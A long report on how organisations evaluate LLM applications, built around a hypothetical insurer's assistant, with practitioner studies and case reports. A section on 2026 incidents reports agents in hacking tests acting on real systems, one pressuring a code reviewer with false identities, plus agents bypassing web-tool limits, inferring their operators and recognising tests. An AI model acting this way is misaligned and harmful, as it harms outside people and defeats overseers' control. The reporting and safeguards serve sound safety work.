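The International Network suggests surveying public benchmarks before writing new ones. For each one, the evaluator reads some items and notes whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. The evaluator also checks the difficulty. If every candidate model scores close to 100%, the benchmark is "saturated" and can't distinguish between them.

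The insurer rejects MMLU for accuracy because its general-knowledge questions test little that is relevant to one home insurance policy. It keeps AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that IMDA recommends for content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries. It takes the attack techniques from BIPIA and rewrites them as repair invoices. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, since both depend on the application's decisions and the data it can access. The insurer therefore has to write its own test items for accuracy, bias and data leakage.

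The Starter Kit gives advice on building tests, which the Network's document does not cover. It recommends involving subject experts and covering the range of topics, levels of difficulty, phrasings and types of user that the application will handle. If good data are scarce, a team can use a program to generate more items from a small set, although these variants provide less evidence than independent questions.

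The kit suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. With 50 prompts, a score of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, so the lower figures are enough to find problems but not to tell two similar versions apart. The Network gives no minimum and recommends calculating the number of prompts from the difference the evaluator needs to detect.

The kit underestimates how many prompts it takes to detect rare failures. According to a footnote, roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. But at that rate, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The correction strengthens the kit's main advice on rare failures, which is to look for them with red teaming. In red teaming, people or programs probe a system and adapt to its replies, so they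 can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts would miss.

### Three separate sets

Before the final test, the insurer's engineers will try different prompts and settings. If they try twenty prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of that score will be luck. The International Network considers this one of the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

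- an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the replies
- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is over

With 200 questions, the insurer could use 4 to explore and 146 to tune, and hold back 50 for the final test. But a score of around 87% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, twice the margin on 200 questions. The Network describes its percentages as a starting point and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The insurer has only a few prompts to compare, so it writes 280 questions and uses 5 to explore, 75 to tune and 200 for the final test. It keeps different wordings of one question in the same set so that the engineers don't tune on near-copies of the final test questions.

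The Network says evaluators comparing several models should always score the outputs in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompt depends on the purpose. If the insurer wants to know whether it can swap in a new model tomorrow, it should keep its current prompt. If it has a month to adapt the assistant, it should tune a prompt for each model, since a prompt that suits one may lower another's performance.

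### Scorers and acceptance criteria

The International Network says evaluators should decide explicitly, as part of the evaluation's design, whether to automate scoring. If they assume scoring will be automated, they may drift towards measuring qualities that a program can easily score. The insurer, for example, might measure whether an answer cites a clause number when it wanted to know whether the answer was correct.

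To check registered claims, the insurer compares the database with the expected result. For written answers, it tries an LLM judge on the 75 tuning questions, which two claims specialists also mark. The specialists find 60 answers right and 15 wrong. The judge accepts 58 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the specialists 91% of the time but passes a third of the wrong answers. Both the Network and IMDA recommend a check like this. The Network doesn't say how much agreement is enough, and the overall agreement rate would have been misleading on its own. The insurer uses the judge for everyday development and has the specialists mark the final test.

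It also fixes its acceptance criteria before the final run. IMDA says there can be no universal threshold, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. The Network's glossary recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start working on the model. That makes it harder to lower the threshold after seeing a disappointing score.

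The insurer wants 95% of answers to be correct. For the pilot, where staff will catch mistakes, it requires 190 right answers out of 200, which is exactly 95%. For a full release, it requires 197, so that the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is also above 95% to allow for the margin of error. For leaks, it requires 300 varied attempts without a failure, which would put the leak rate at or below about 1%.

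### From the first run to a decision

The International Network advises starting with small runs and moving to the full test only when everything works. The insurer runs its five exploratory questions and finds that the logs don't show which policy passages the assistant read. It fixes this, then confirms that an agent that does nothing fails the claims tasks and that the reference solution passes them.

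A provider may serve a model in a degraded form, for example with its numbers rounded to save memory. To detect this, an evaluator can run a few hundred items from a benchmark for which the developer has published a score, and compare the results. The Network suggests using the exploratory set for this comparison, but a set of five items is far too small. Even a perfect score on five items is compatible with a true success rate of 57%.

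The Network also asks evaluators to record the following for each run:

- the model's version, its provider and any known details of how the provider serves it
- the version of the evaluation and of its code
- the prompts, the temperature and the reasoning effort (how much a model "thinks" before it answers)
- the scoring rules, the number of trials per item and how the evaluator combined them
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
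- everything the model received and produced, and a separate log of the judge's work
- whether the run was for debugging, tuning or the final result
- the settings that evaluators tried and rejected, with reasons

This list was written for models, so an insurer testing an application should add the version of the policy document, the search component and the filters.

In the full run, the assistant gets 174 of the 200 questions right. The staff read the transcripts of the 26 failures and find that in 12, the search returned the wrong passage. In 9, the assistant found the right clause but left out an exception, and in 2 it refused to answer. In the last 3, the assistant was right and the reference answer was wrong. Checking only the failures would bias the score upwards, so a specialist also rechecks the reference answers behind the passes and finds one answer wrongly marked correct. The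 corrected score is 176, or 88%, which is too low even for the pilot.

Evaluators should read the transcripts of failed items, but they shouldn't tune a system on the evaluation set. These two pieces of guidance conflict, because once the engineers have read these 200 questions and fixed the causes of the failures, the questions can no longer provide an independent result. The insurer moves them to the tuning set and writes 200 new ones. This takes a lot of work, which a team can reduce by reading mostly transcripts from the tuning set and keeping the final test for versions it expects to pass.

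The next version gets 192 of the new questions right and passes the test for leaks, so it qualifies for the pilot but not for a full release. The insurer also has to decide how much of this to publish. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details that would help attackers or contaminate the test.

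### After release

IMDA designed the Starter Kit for testing before release but considers monitoring afterwards essential. In the pilot, staff notice that the assistant often makes mistakes when customers have two policies, which none of the test questions covered. The insurer writes 30 new items based on these conversations and reports their score separately. Because the new items come from failures, mixing them with the original ones would make the assistant look worse than it is for customers in general, and would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

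Version numbers help distinguish such changes. Under the scheme the International Network suggests, correcting a faulty scorer might take the test from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, adding the new items might take it to 1.1.0, and a major redesign would make it 2.0.0.

The insurer repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the search component or the policy. A change to the policy also requires changes to the test. For example, if cover for water damage in an empty home now stops after 45 days instead of 30, a test that still uses the old reference answer would mark a correct reply as wrong.

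The judge model can change too. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, used an LLM judge to test models that recommended homes to buyers. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA warns that a provider could retire the judge model and break the whole test, and asks for a documented plan for replacing it. The insurer could keep a few hundred answers marked by its specialists and try any new judge on them first.

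### A framework for an organisation's own aims

Not every evaluation fits this sequence. A hospital might want to know whether an AI system saves nurses time, which no benchmark can show. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft framework for such cases, open for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. It covers the test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents.

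The result of the method is a TEVV-Athlon, an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. For the hospital, a Block might concern time saved, an Event might be a week of use on one ward, and a Tool might be a timesheet. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages:

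1. Articulate and organise: the hospital states what it wants to achieve and plans the assessment around it.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how, such as minutes spent on notes per patient.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the assessment and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for its decision, including where the evidence is too thin.

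Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. An engineer who knows that the insurer's assistant needs 190 right answers has a reason to optimise it for that test. To counter this, NIST proposes combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use. Marks welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests, but expects auditors and executives to push for turning the framework into one. Without a standard list, two hospitals that each design their own TEVV-Athlon may not be able to compare their results.

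### Validity in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers companies that provide models, so most of it doesn't apply to an insurer that builds on one. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which are standard terms in research. A result has internal validity if it reflects what the model did rather than a flaw in the test, such as a scorer that compares the reference solution with itself. It has external validity if it also holds in real conditions, and it is reproducible if someone else can repeat the test and get the same result.

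External validity is probably the hardest to demonstrate. The Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests it is being tested. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that. The insurer could ask its model's provider for its evidence on all three properties, but would still need to test its own assistant.

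### Where the documents differ

| Document | Status | What it tests | Where the items come from | Agents | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Models and agents | Benchmarks that the evaluator selects | Covered | Covered |
| International Network | Published July 2026 | Models | Existing evaluations | Left out | Left out |
| IMDA Starter Kit | Version 1.0, January 2026 | Text applications | Public benchmarks or new items | Planned | Covered |
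| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Draft, August 2026 | Any AI system | The organisation's own design | Covered | Covered |

The International Network's document is the narrowest. It doesn't cover how to build tests, evaluate agents or interpret results. It also leaves out red teaming, expert assessment, tests of a model's behavioural tendencies, and uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do a task. An insurer that relied on it alone would learn how to run a benchmark properly, but not how to test an assistant that registers claims or decide whether a score of 88% should lead to a release.

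Other documents are filling some of these gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence".) UK AISI says the Network's next best practices will pay particular attention to agents. No document yet settles what a small team should skip. The Network says this is still an open question, while INESIA advises starting with light tests and going further only if they find something.

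### Comments on the NIST draft

NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, but some organisations released their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) comes from the researchers who tested agents with repeated and reworded tasks. They praise the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on capability. They want reliability added to its four design principles, which are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. Evaluators would measure reliability much as the researchers did in their own study.

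The researchers also want reports to state whether a person will check the system's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to draft replies for staff, but not to send them unsupervised. They add that an average doesn't show how bad the failures are, since a badly formatted answer and an unauthorised purchase each count as one error.

The main objection to this proposal is its cost. The draft treats the number of trials as a trade-off between expense and uncertainty. Five runs of the insurer's 200 questions, plus one run of five rewordings of each question, would produce 2,000 answers to mark. For a service that only answers questions, the insurer might reasonably do this on a sample. Full testing is easier to justify for registering claims, where a program can do the marking and a mistake affects a customer's record.

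NFHA and 17 other organisations argue in their letter that the most important choices come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure. In its housing test, NFHA looked for racial steering, in which a system recommends different neighbourhoods to buyers of different races. It found that even a well-run evaluation can miss such harms if evaluators don't include them in the objective. Manual checks also found fabricated content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common these problems were.

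NFHA wants evaluators to test for disparate treatment, where a system responds differently to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group. It also asks for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, a role for legal and compliance staff, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

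NIST doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either letter. The International Network's document, published four months later, refers readers to the Princeton team's research and recommends several trials per item, but leaves agent reliability out of scope. The closest official advice on discrimination is in the Starter Kit, which came out before the letters. Its perturbation tests change one attribute of a case and check whether the result changes, while its parity tests compare results across groups. The insurer could send each of 100 urgent questions under two customer names and count how often only one version reaches a member of staff.

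IMDA lets each organisation define fairness for its own use, while NFHA wants civil rights law to set the standard in the fields that law covers. Under IMDA's approach, an insurer could pass the kit's tests using its own definition and still break the law.

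## What practitioners say they do: interviews and surveys

People who build AI products describe a messier process than the one in official guidance, which runs in order from a decision to a final test. The most detailed account comes from van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The interviewees included engineers, designers, researchers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Like the insurer, most of them built products on another company's model. Their products included in-car voice assistants, legal document analysis and a system that writes up clinical conversations.

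### How product teams test

| Method | Interviewees who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal checks | 12 of 19 | Trying some prompts and judging whether the replies feel right |
| User feedback | 17 of 19 | Thumbs-up buttons, or watching people use the product |
| Expert review | 15 of 19 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 of 19 | F1 scores, or an LLM judge |

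The counts show how many people mentioned each method, but not how much they relied on it.

Interviewees often called the informal checks "vibe checks", and only three could describe theirs at all clearly. One of them, who designed a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters, read the replies aloud and gave each a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Another interviewee used informal checks to work out what to look for, then generated more replies with various models and settings for users to rate.

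Several interviewees doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A legal research tool, for example, can fail in many ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which failure occurred. Watching people use a system can reveal more. In one test, a system did something only loosely related to the user's request. The engineers saw this as a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly the right thing.

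No interviewee reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite such as MMLU to evaluate a product, although some used leaderboards to shortlist models. One interviewee called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product, and companies in Singapore's testing pilot made a similar complaint about ready-made benchmarks. Three interviewees used LLM judges, but another had rejected them because nobody could trace how a judge reached its verdict.

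Some teams chose a measure because colleagues would accept or understand it. One team settled on groundedness (whether an answer is based on the customer's documents) because colleagues objected to it least. Another chose F1 because it wanted one number that people could follow, even if they didn't know what an F1 score was. For the insurer's assistant, F1 alone wouldn't show whether the errors were needless handovers or missed emergencies.

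### From a score to a fix

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had collected results that they didn't know how to turn into improvements, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. A member of the groundedness team asked what they would do if the product scored 0.5. The best answer was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

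A score of 0.5 could come from the prompt, the search component, the model or a combination of them. Comments from users can be just as hard to act on. A young Black woman who tried one chatbot found it patronising, which its developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or something else.

Changing one component at a time can help to find the cause. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 100 tuning questions, and the current policy supports only 50 of the answers. The engineers try three changes, and go back to the original version before each one:

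| Change | Supported answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Staff pick the right policy passages by hand | 82 |
| Stricter prompt | 56 |
| Newer model | 53 |

With the hand-picked passages, 36 unsupported answers become supported and 4 supported answers become unsupported, a gain of 32 points with a margin of error of about 11. The stricter prompt fixes 11 answers and spoils 5, a gain of 6 points with a margin of error of about 8, so this gain could be due to chance. Staff can't pick passages for every customer, but the experiment shows that the engineers should work on the search component first.

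This method can miss interactions between components. When the engineers retry the stricter prompt with the right passages in place, the score rises from 82 to 93. The prompt had seemed almost useless because the model couldn't rely on a clause it never received. After fixing a large fault, the engineers should retry changes that failed earlier. Even once they find the cause of a bad result, the insurer still has to decide which score would block a release.

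Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three strategies:

- **Evaluation by design.** A team plans its tests while it designs the product. For each component, it writes down the likeliest failure, how it would notice, and what it could adjust. One interviewee started from outcomes the team wanted to avoid and tied every test to a requirement, so a failed test pointed to the requirement that the product had not met.
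- **Continuous sense-making.** The team keeps a shared log of what it notices, meets for half an hour a week to update its criteria, and asks experts to explain why an answer is wrong.
- **Incremental changes.** The team changes one thing at a time, as in the example above, and records the date, the effect and whether it kept the change.

The strategies take little effort to try, and one team said that keeping records of its evaluations had saved it weeks. But the strategies come from related research and from what apparently successful teams said about themselves, and the study didn't test whether they work elsewhere.

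### Criteria that change during grading

Even a team that knows what it wants to measure may change its mind after seeing some of a model's answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades.

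Two participants required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun. At first, they failed any output that broke this rule, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three would fail under the first version and pass under the second, so the pass rate could rise without any improvement in the model. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

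Each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have stopped changing with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep coming. They compare the process to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that existing rules don't answer.

This conflicts with the official advice to fix criteria in advance. A sensible compromise for the insurer is to let its specialists revise the criteria while they read answers to the tuning questions, have them regrade the earlier answers, and then fix the criteria before the final test.

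A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), suggests writing some criteria before looking at any answers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked experts and lay users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria, first from the prompt alone and then after reading answers. Five language models did the same. The experts' criteria focused on facts and preventing misconceptions, the lay users' on presentation and ease of use, and the models' on whether an answer followed the immediate instructions.

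After reading the outputs, all three groups wrote more similar criteria because they based them on features of those outputs. Such criteria can agree and still miss what the outputs leave out. For example, if an answer about water damage omits an exception, someone who derives criteria from that answer may not think to require the exception. The people in the study did respond to errors and gaps, but the language models didn't.

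### Earlier and later surveys

Practitioners relied on manual checking before today's products existed. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61, about half of them academics. In the survey, 77% said they always or often inspected outputs manually, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. More respondents considered manual inspection reliable (71%) than automatic metrics (50%). Even so, 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. The product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed three years later tended to choose a few measures they could act on.

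*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses at Microsoft, 182 of which covered products built on LLMs. Manual effort was a problem for 76.6% of respondents, and 36.3% said they lacked proper evaluation mechanisms. About half had tried LLM judges, and hardly any of them found the judges useless, although 65.6% of respondents agreed that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable. Some teams used a judge to check code syntax, which an ordinary program can do exactly. All the teams interviewed released new features to a small group first, which gave them some protection against problems their tests missed.

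*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that organisations had deployed or were piloting. In 15 of its 20 case studies, teams had no benchmark set, not even one of their own, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In its survey, 74% of respondents used human checks, 52% LLM judges and 42% fixed rules. The 74% includes cases where experts approve an agent's actions during live use, so it doesn't measure testing before release. Every case-study team with an LLM judge also used human reviewers. Some sent experts the answers that the judge scored with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

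The same study helps to explain why so few teams had automated tests. A coding agent's work can be compiled and run within minutes, but a team whose agent helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering, between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80. Teams increasingly defined their evaluations early and used them to guide development, and one interviewee's company built its own benchmarks for almost every feature. But 18 of the 20 interviewees said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Existing tests sometimes rejected solutions that were better than the ones the test writers had in mind, and the same agent could score differently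 on two runs. Results could also change when a provider updated its model, even if the team had changed nothing.

Organisations with a social mission often start by asking whether people will use a tool. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) describes interviews by the research organisation IDinsight with groups working in health, justice and public services. Cliniva, a women's health provider, showed users a rough version of its WhatsApp chatbot before testing the model's answers in depth, because its biggest uncertainty was whether anyone would want to use the chatbot.

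Other groups looked for early signs of benefit. Pinky Promise, a reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms go away. These outcomes matter more than an accuracy score, but a bad result could come from the advice, the product's design or a patient's circumstances. Groups in medicine and law found expert review slow and expensive but saw no way to avoid it.

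### Who answered, and when

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. People may describe the process they wish they followed, or forget to mention checks so routine that they no longer notice them. Shankar and colleagues instead watched people grade, although on a task the researchers had chosen.

The samples are also small and not random. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably attracted people with an interest in evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it. At Microsoft, the researchers emailed 12,878 people and fewer than 3% responded. Only 31 people answered the question that produced the 74% figure for human checks, so even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 86%. Fuletra and You give no counts, and they name most of the organisations they describe,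 which gives those organisations a reason to present themselves well.

Much of the evidence is about simpler products than today's. Most of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked on chatbots, document search or summaries. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Practitioners can easily get a feel for a chatbot by reading thirty replies, but not for agents that produce millions of tokens, as they did in the trial of Transect. The interviews by Lyu and colleagues are the most recent, but 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so their experience may be a poor guide to an insurer's.

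### Will informal checks last?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual, informal testing is a necessary response to products whose quality depends on context and on who is judging, whereas earlier researchers mostly treated it as a problem to solve with better methods. Van der Maden's group points out that such testing keeps turning up in studies of very different teams, but this is fairly weak evidence, since teams might also stick with informal checks out of habit or for lack of time.

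Criteria drift is stronger evidence for their view. If people discover what they want partly by reading outputs, tests written beforehand can't replace that reading. Some qualities may also be hard to define. A coding specialist whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that the best senior developers stand out largely for their taste, and asked how anyone could define or measure it.

Eleven of the 19 interviewees were trying to turn their informal checks into something reusable, and one said that unsystematic evaluations had not influenced the design at all. Informal checks are also bad at finding rare failures. If 1% of replies are seriously wrong, someone who reads 30 of them has a 74% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. A written test also lets a team compare a model before and after the provider updates it, which the team can't do reliably from memory.

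A team might move from human review to LLM judges, as Intelehealth, a telemedicine non-profit, is starting to do. Doctors used to review most of its AI system's diagnoses and treatment recommendations, and the judges are trained on those reviews. New kinds of cases will probably need doctors to review them again.

Van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to record and systematise their impressions, so the two sides partly agree. They still disagree about whether a written test can eventually replace people's judgement, and the answer probably varies from one quality to another. The insurer could ask two specialists to write down what makes a reply patronising and then mark the same 50 replies separately. If they mostly agree, they have a rubric that other people, and perhaps an LLM judge, can try to apply. If they don't, the insurer will still need people to read the replies, preferably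 including some of its customers.

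## Case reports from organisations that test AI systems

Case reports name the organisation and usually the system, whereas interviewees mostly describe their habits, often without naming their product. Some reports include counts that outsiders can compare with other accounts, but the publisher decides what to leave out. The most detailed reports come from specialist evaluators, whose main work is testing advanced models. Airlines, banks and hospitals have also taken part in published tests of their own applications, and their position is closer to the insurer's.

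### The infrastructure behind a specialist's tests

The UK AI Security Institute released its Engineering Playbook in June 2026, two years after Inspect. To test the most advanced models, researchers need, besides a harness, somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track calls to model providers, and computers to host models. The playbook divides the full system into five layers. Its summary gives no staff numbers or costs, so the last column below is an inference from what each layer does.

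| Layer | Purpose | What an organisation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Repeatable tests that work across providers and with agents | People who can write items and scorers, and a budget for calls to models |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test | Containers or virtual machines, and someone to set and check the network rules |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and model providers, for auditing and cost control | A service that controls access, records calls and tracks spending |
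| Run | A machine, data and computing power for each researcher, and a way to deploy applications | A shared platform with user permissions, and engineers to maintain it |
| Scale | Hosting for the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download | Supercomputer-scale hardware and specialists to run it |

The institute suggests that organisations could use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI", but they can also adopt individual components. The insurer rents its model from a provider, so it has no use for Scale. It needs Evaluate, a sandbox with a test copy of its claims database, and a simple form of Connect, such as a separate account with a spending limit. Even the first layer can take a lot of work. By November 2024, the AI Security Institute had spent thousands of staff hours building its sets of tests.

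Isolation also has to limit what an agent can read. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in April 2026 staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may also work out that it is being tested.

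### Why two other evaluators use Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. It switched because Inspect offered secure agent sandboxes and interpretability tools (for studying what happens inside a model) that Apollo would have needed months to develop. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

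METR built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect, and it contributes code to Inspect itself so it can run larger and more complex evaluations.

Both accounts come from the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the Playbook, which doesn't mention anyone who tried Inspect and stopped using it. Apollo's decision is still stronger evidence than praise, because replacing a working framework takes effort. Apollo's reasons mostly concern agents, so they matter less to a company whose assistant only answers questions.

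Because Apollo, METR and several government institutes all use Inspect, a fault in the harness could affect all their results at once, just as a fault in a shared test could.

### Agents that acted on real systems

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents that were supposed to be solving a hacking exercise on a simulated network had been targeting real people and organisations on the internet. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, seven models worked on the exercise in a total of 122 runs, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused,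 and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

To see the most that the models could do, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

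Other parts of the set-up also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents that had all the necessary instructions did the same, so the faulty prompt can't be the full explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

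Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way, even under the same conditions, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. UK AISI also says it can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

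Anthropic had similar problems in tests that a partner built for it. On 30 July, it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, and the models may have explained away the contrary evidence they encountered.

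Anthropic first searched for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The reviewer came from the same model family as the agents under investigation, which is one reason to want an outside check.

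Less serious cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

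Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. The incidents did advertise the models' abilities, but they also exposed poor monitoring at the institute and poor coordination at Anthropic, and both organisations stopped some of their tests as a result. The institute's figures are also consistent with Anthropic's, although neither organisation is neutral.

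### What the evaluators changed

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. In September, the institute published results from a new evaluation of whether models carry out similar attacks in simulation. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

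Anthropic found that it had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out what it now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

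- Use a sandbox with no internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor every run live, and end it if the agent goes beyond its limits.

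The fourth rule follows from the July incidents. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, but a false statement about the network gives the agent reason to doubt that anything it sees is real.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. A model tested without it may look less capable than it is. The UK institute hopes that finer network controls will let it keep some of the realism.

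An insurer's tests are far less dangerous, but it could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose the assistant emails a repair firm whenever it registers a claim. Using a test copy of the database protects customers' records, but if the email tool is still live, a test with 200 claims could lead the firm to send plumbers to 200 houses that have no leak. The insurer should replace the email tool with a dummy, tell the assistant not to contact anyone outside the test, and run a few test claims with someone watching.

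### Singapore's pilot with 17 applications

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025, paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside tester had to test the application as well as its model. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* summarises the results for 17 deployers and 16 testing firms across 10 industries. Twelve applications were for internal users and five for customers or the public. The participants included Changi General Hospital, which summarises medical reports with AI, and the bank UOB, which has an internal question-and-answer chatbot.

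Most deployers cared about three risks: inaccurate or unstable answers, breaches of rules specific to their field, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmark data, except to test customer-facing applications for harmful content. Most tests used items written for the application, and many testers added attacks or simulated conversations to cover unusual situations. This fits what van der Maden and colleagues heard from product teams.

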